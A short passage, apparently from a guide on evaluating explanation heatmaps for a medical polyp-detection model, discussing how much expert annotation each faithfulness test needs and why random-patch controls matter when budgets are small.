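The amount of annotation needed depends on the claim. Deletion, keep and context tests need none if the target region is the predicted mask. Measuring the share of heat on the polyp requires an expert to outline the polyp in all 200 images, and the developer's repainting test requires someone to mark the forceps in 40. Doctors have little time, so their ratings are best left until a map has passed the other tests.

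An evaluator with a small budget should test at fewer areas before dropping the controls. More areas add detail to a comparison, but without the random patches, the sharp map's deletion result of 0.24 would have looked like evidence of faithfulness.
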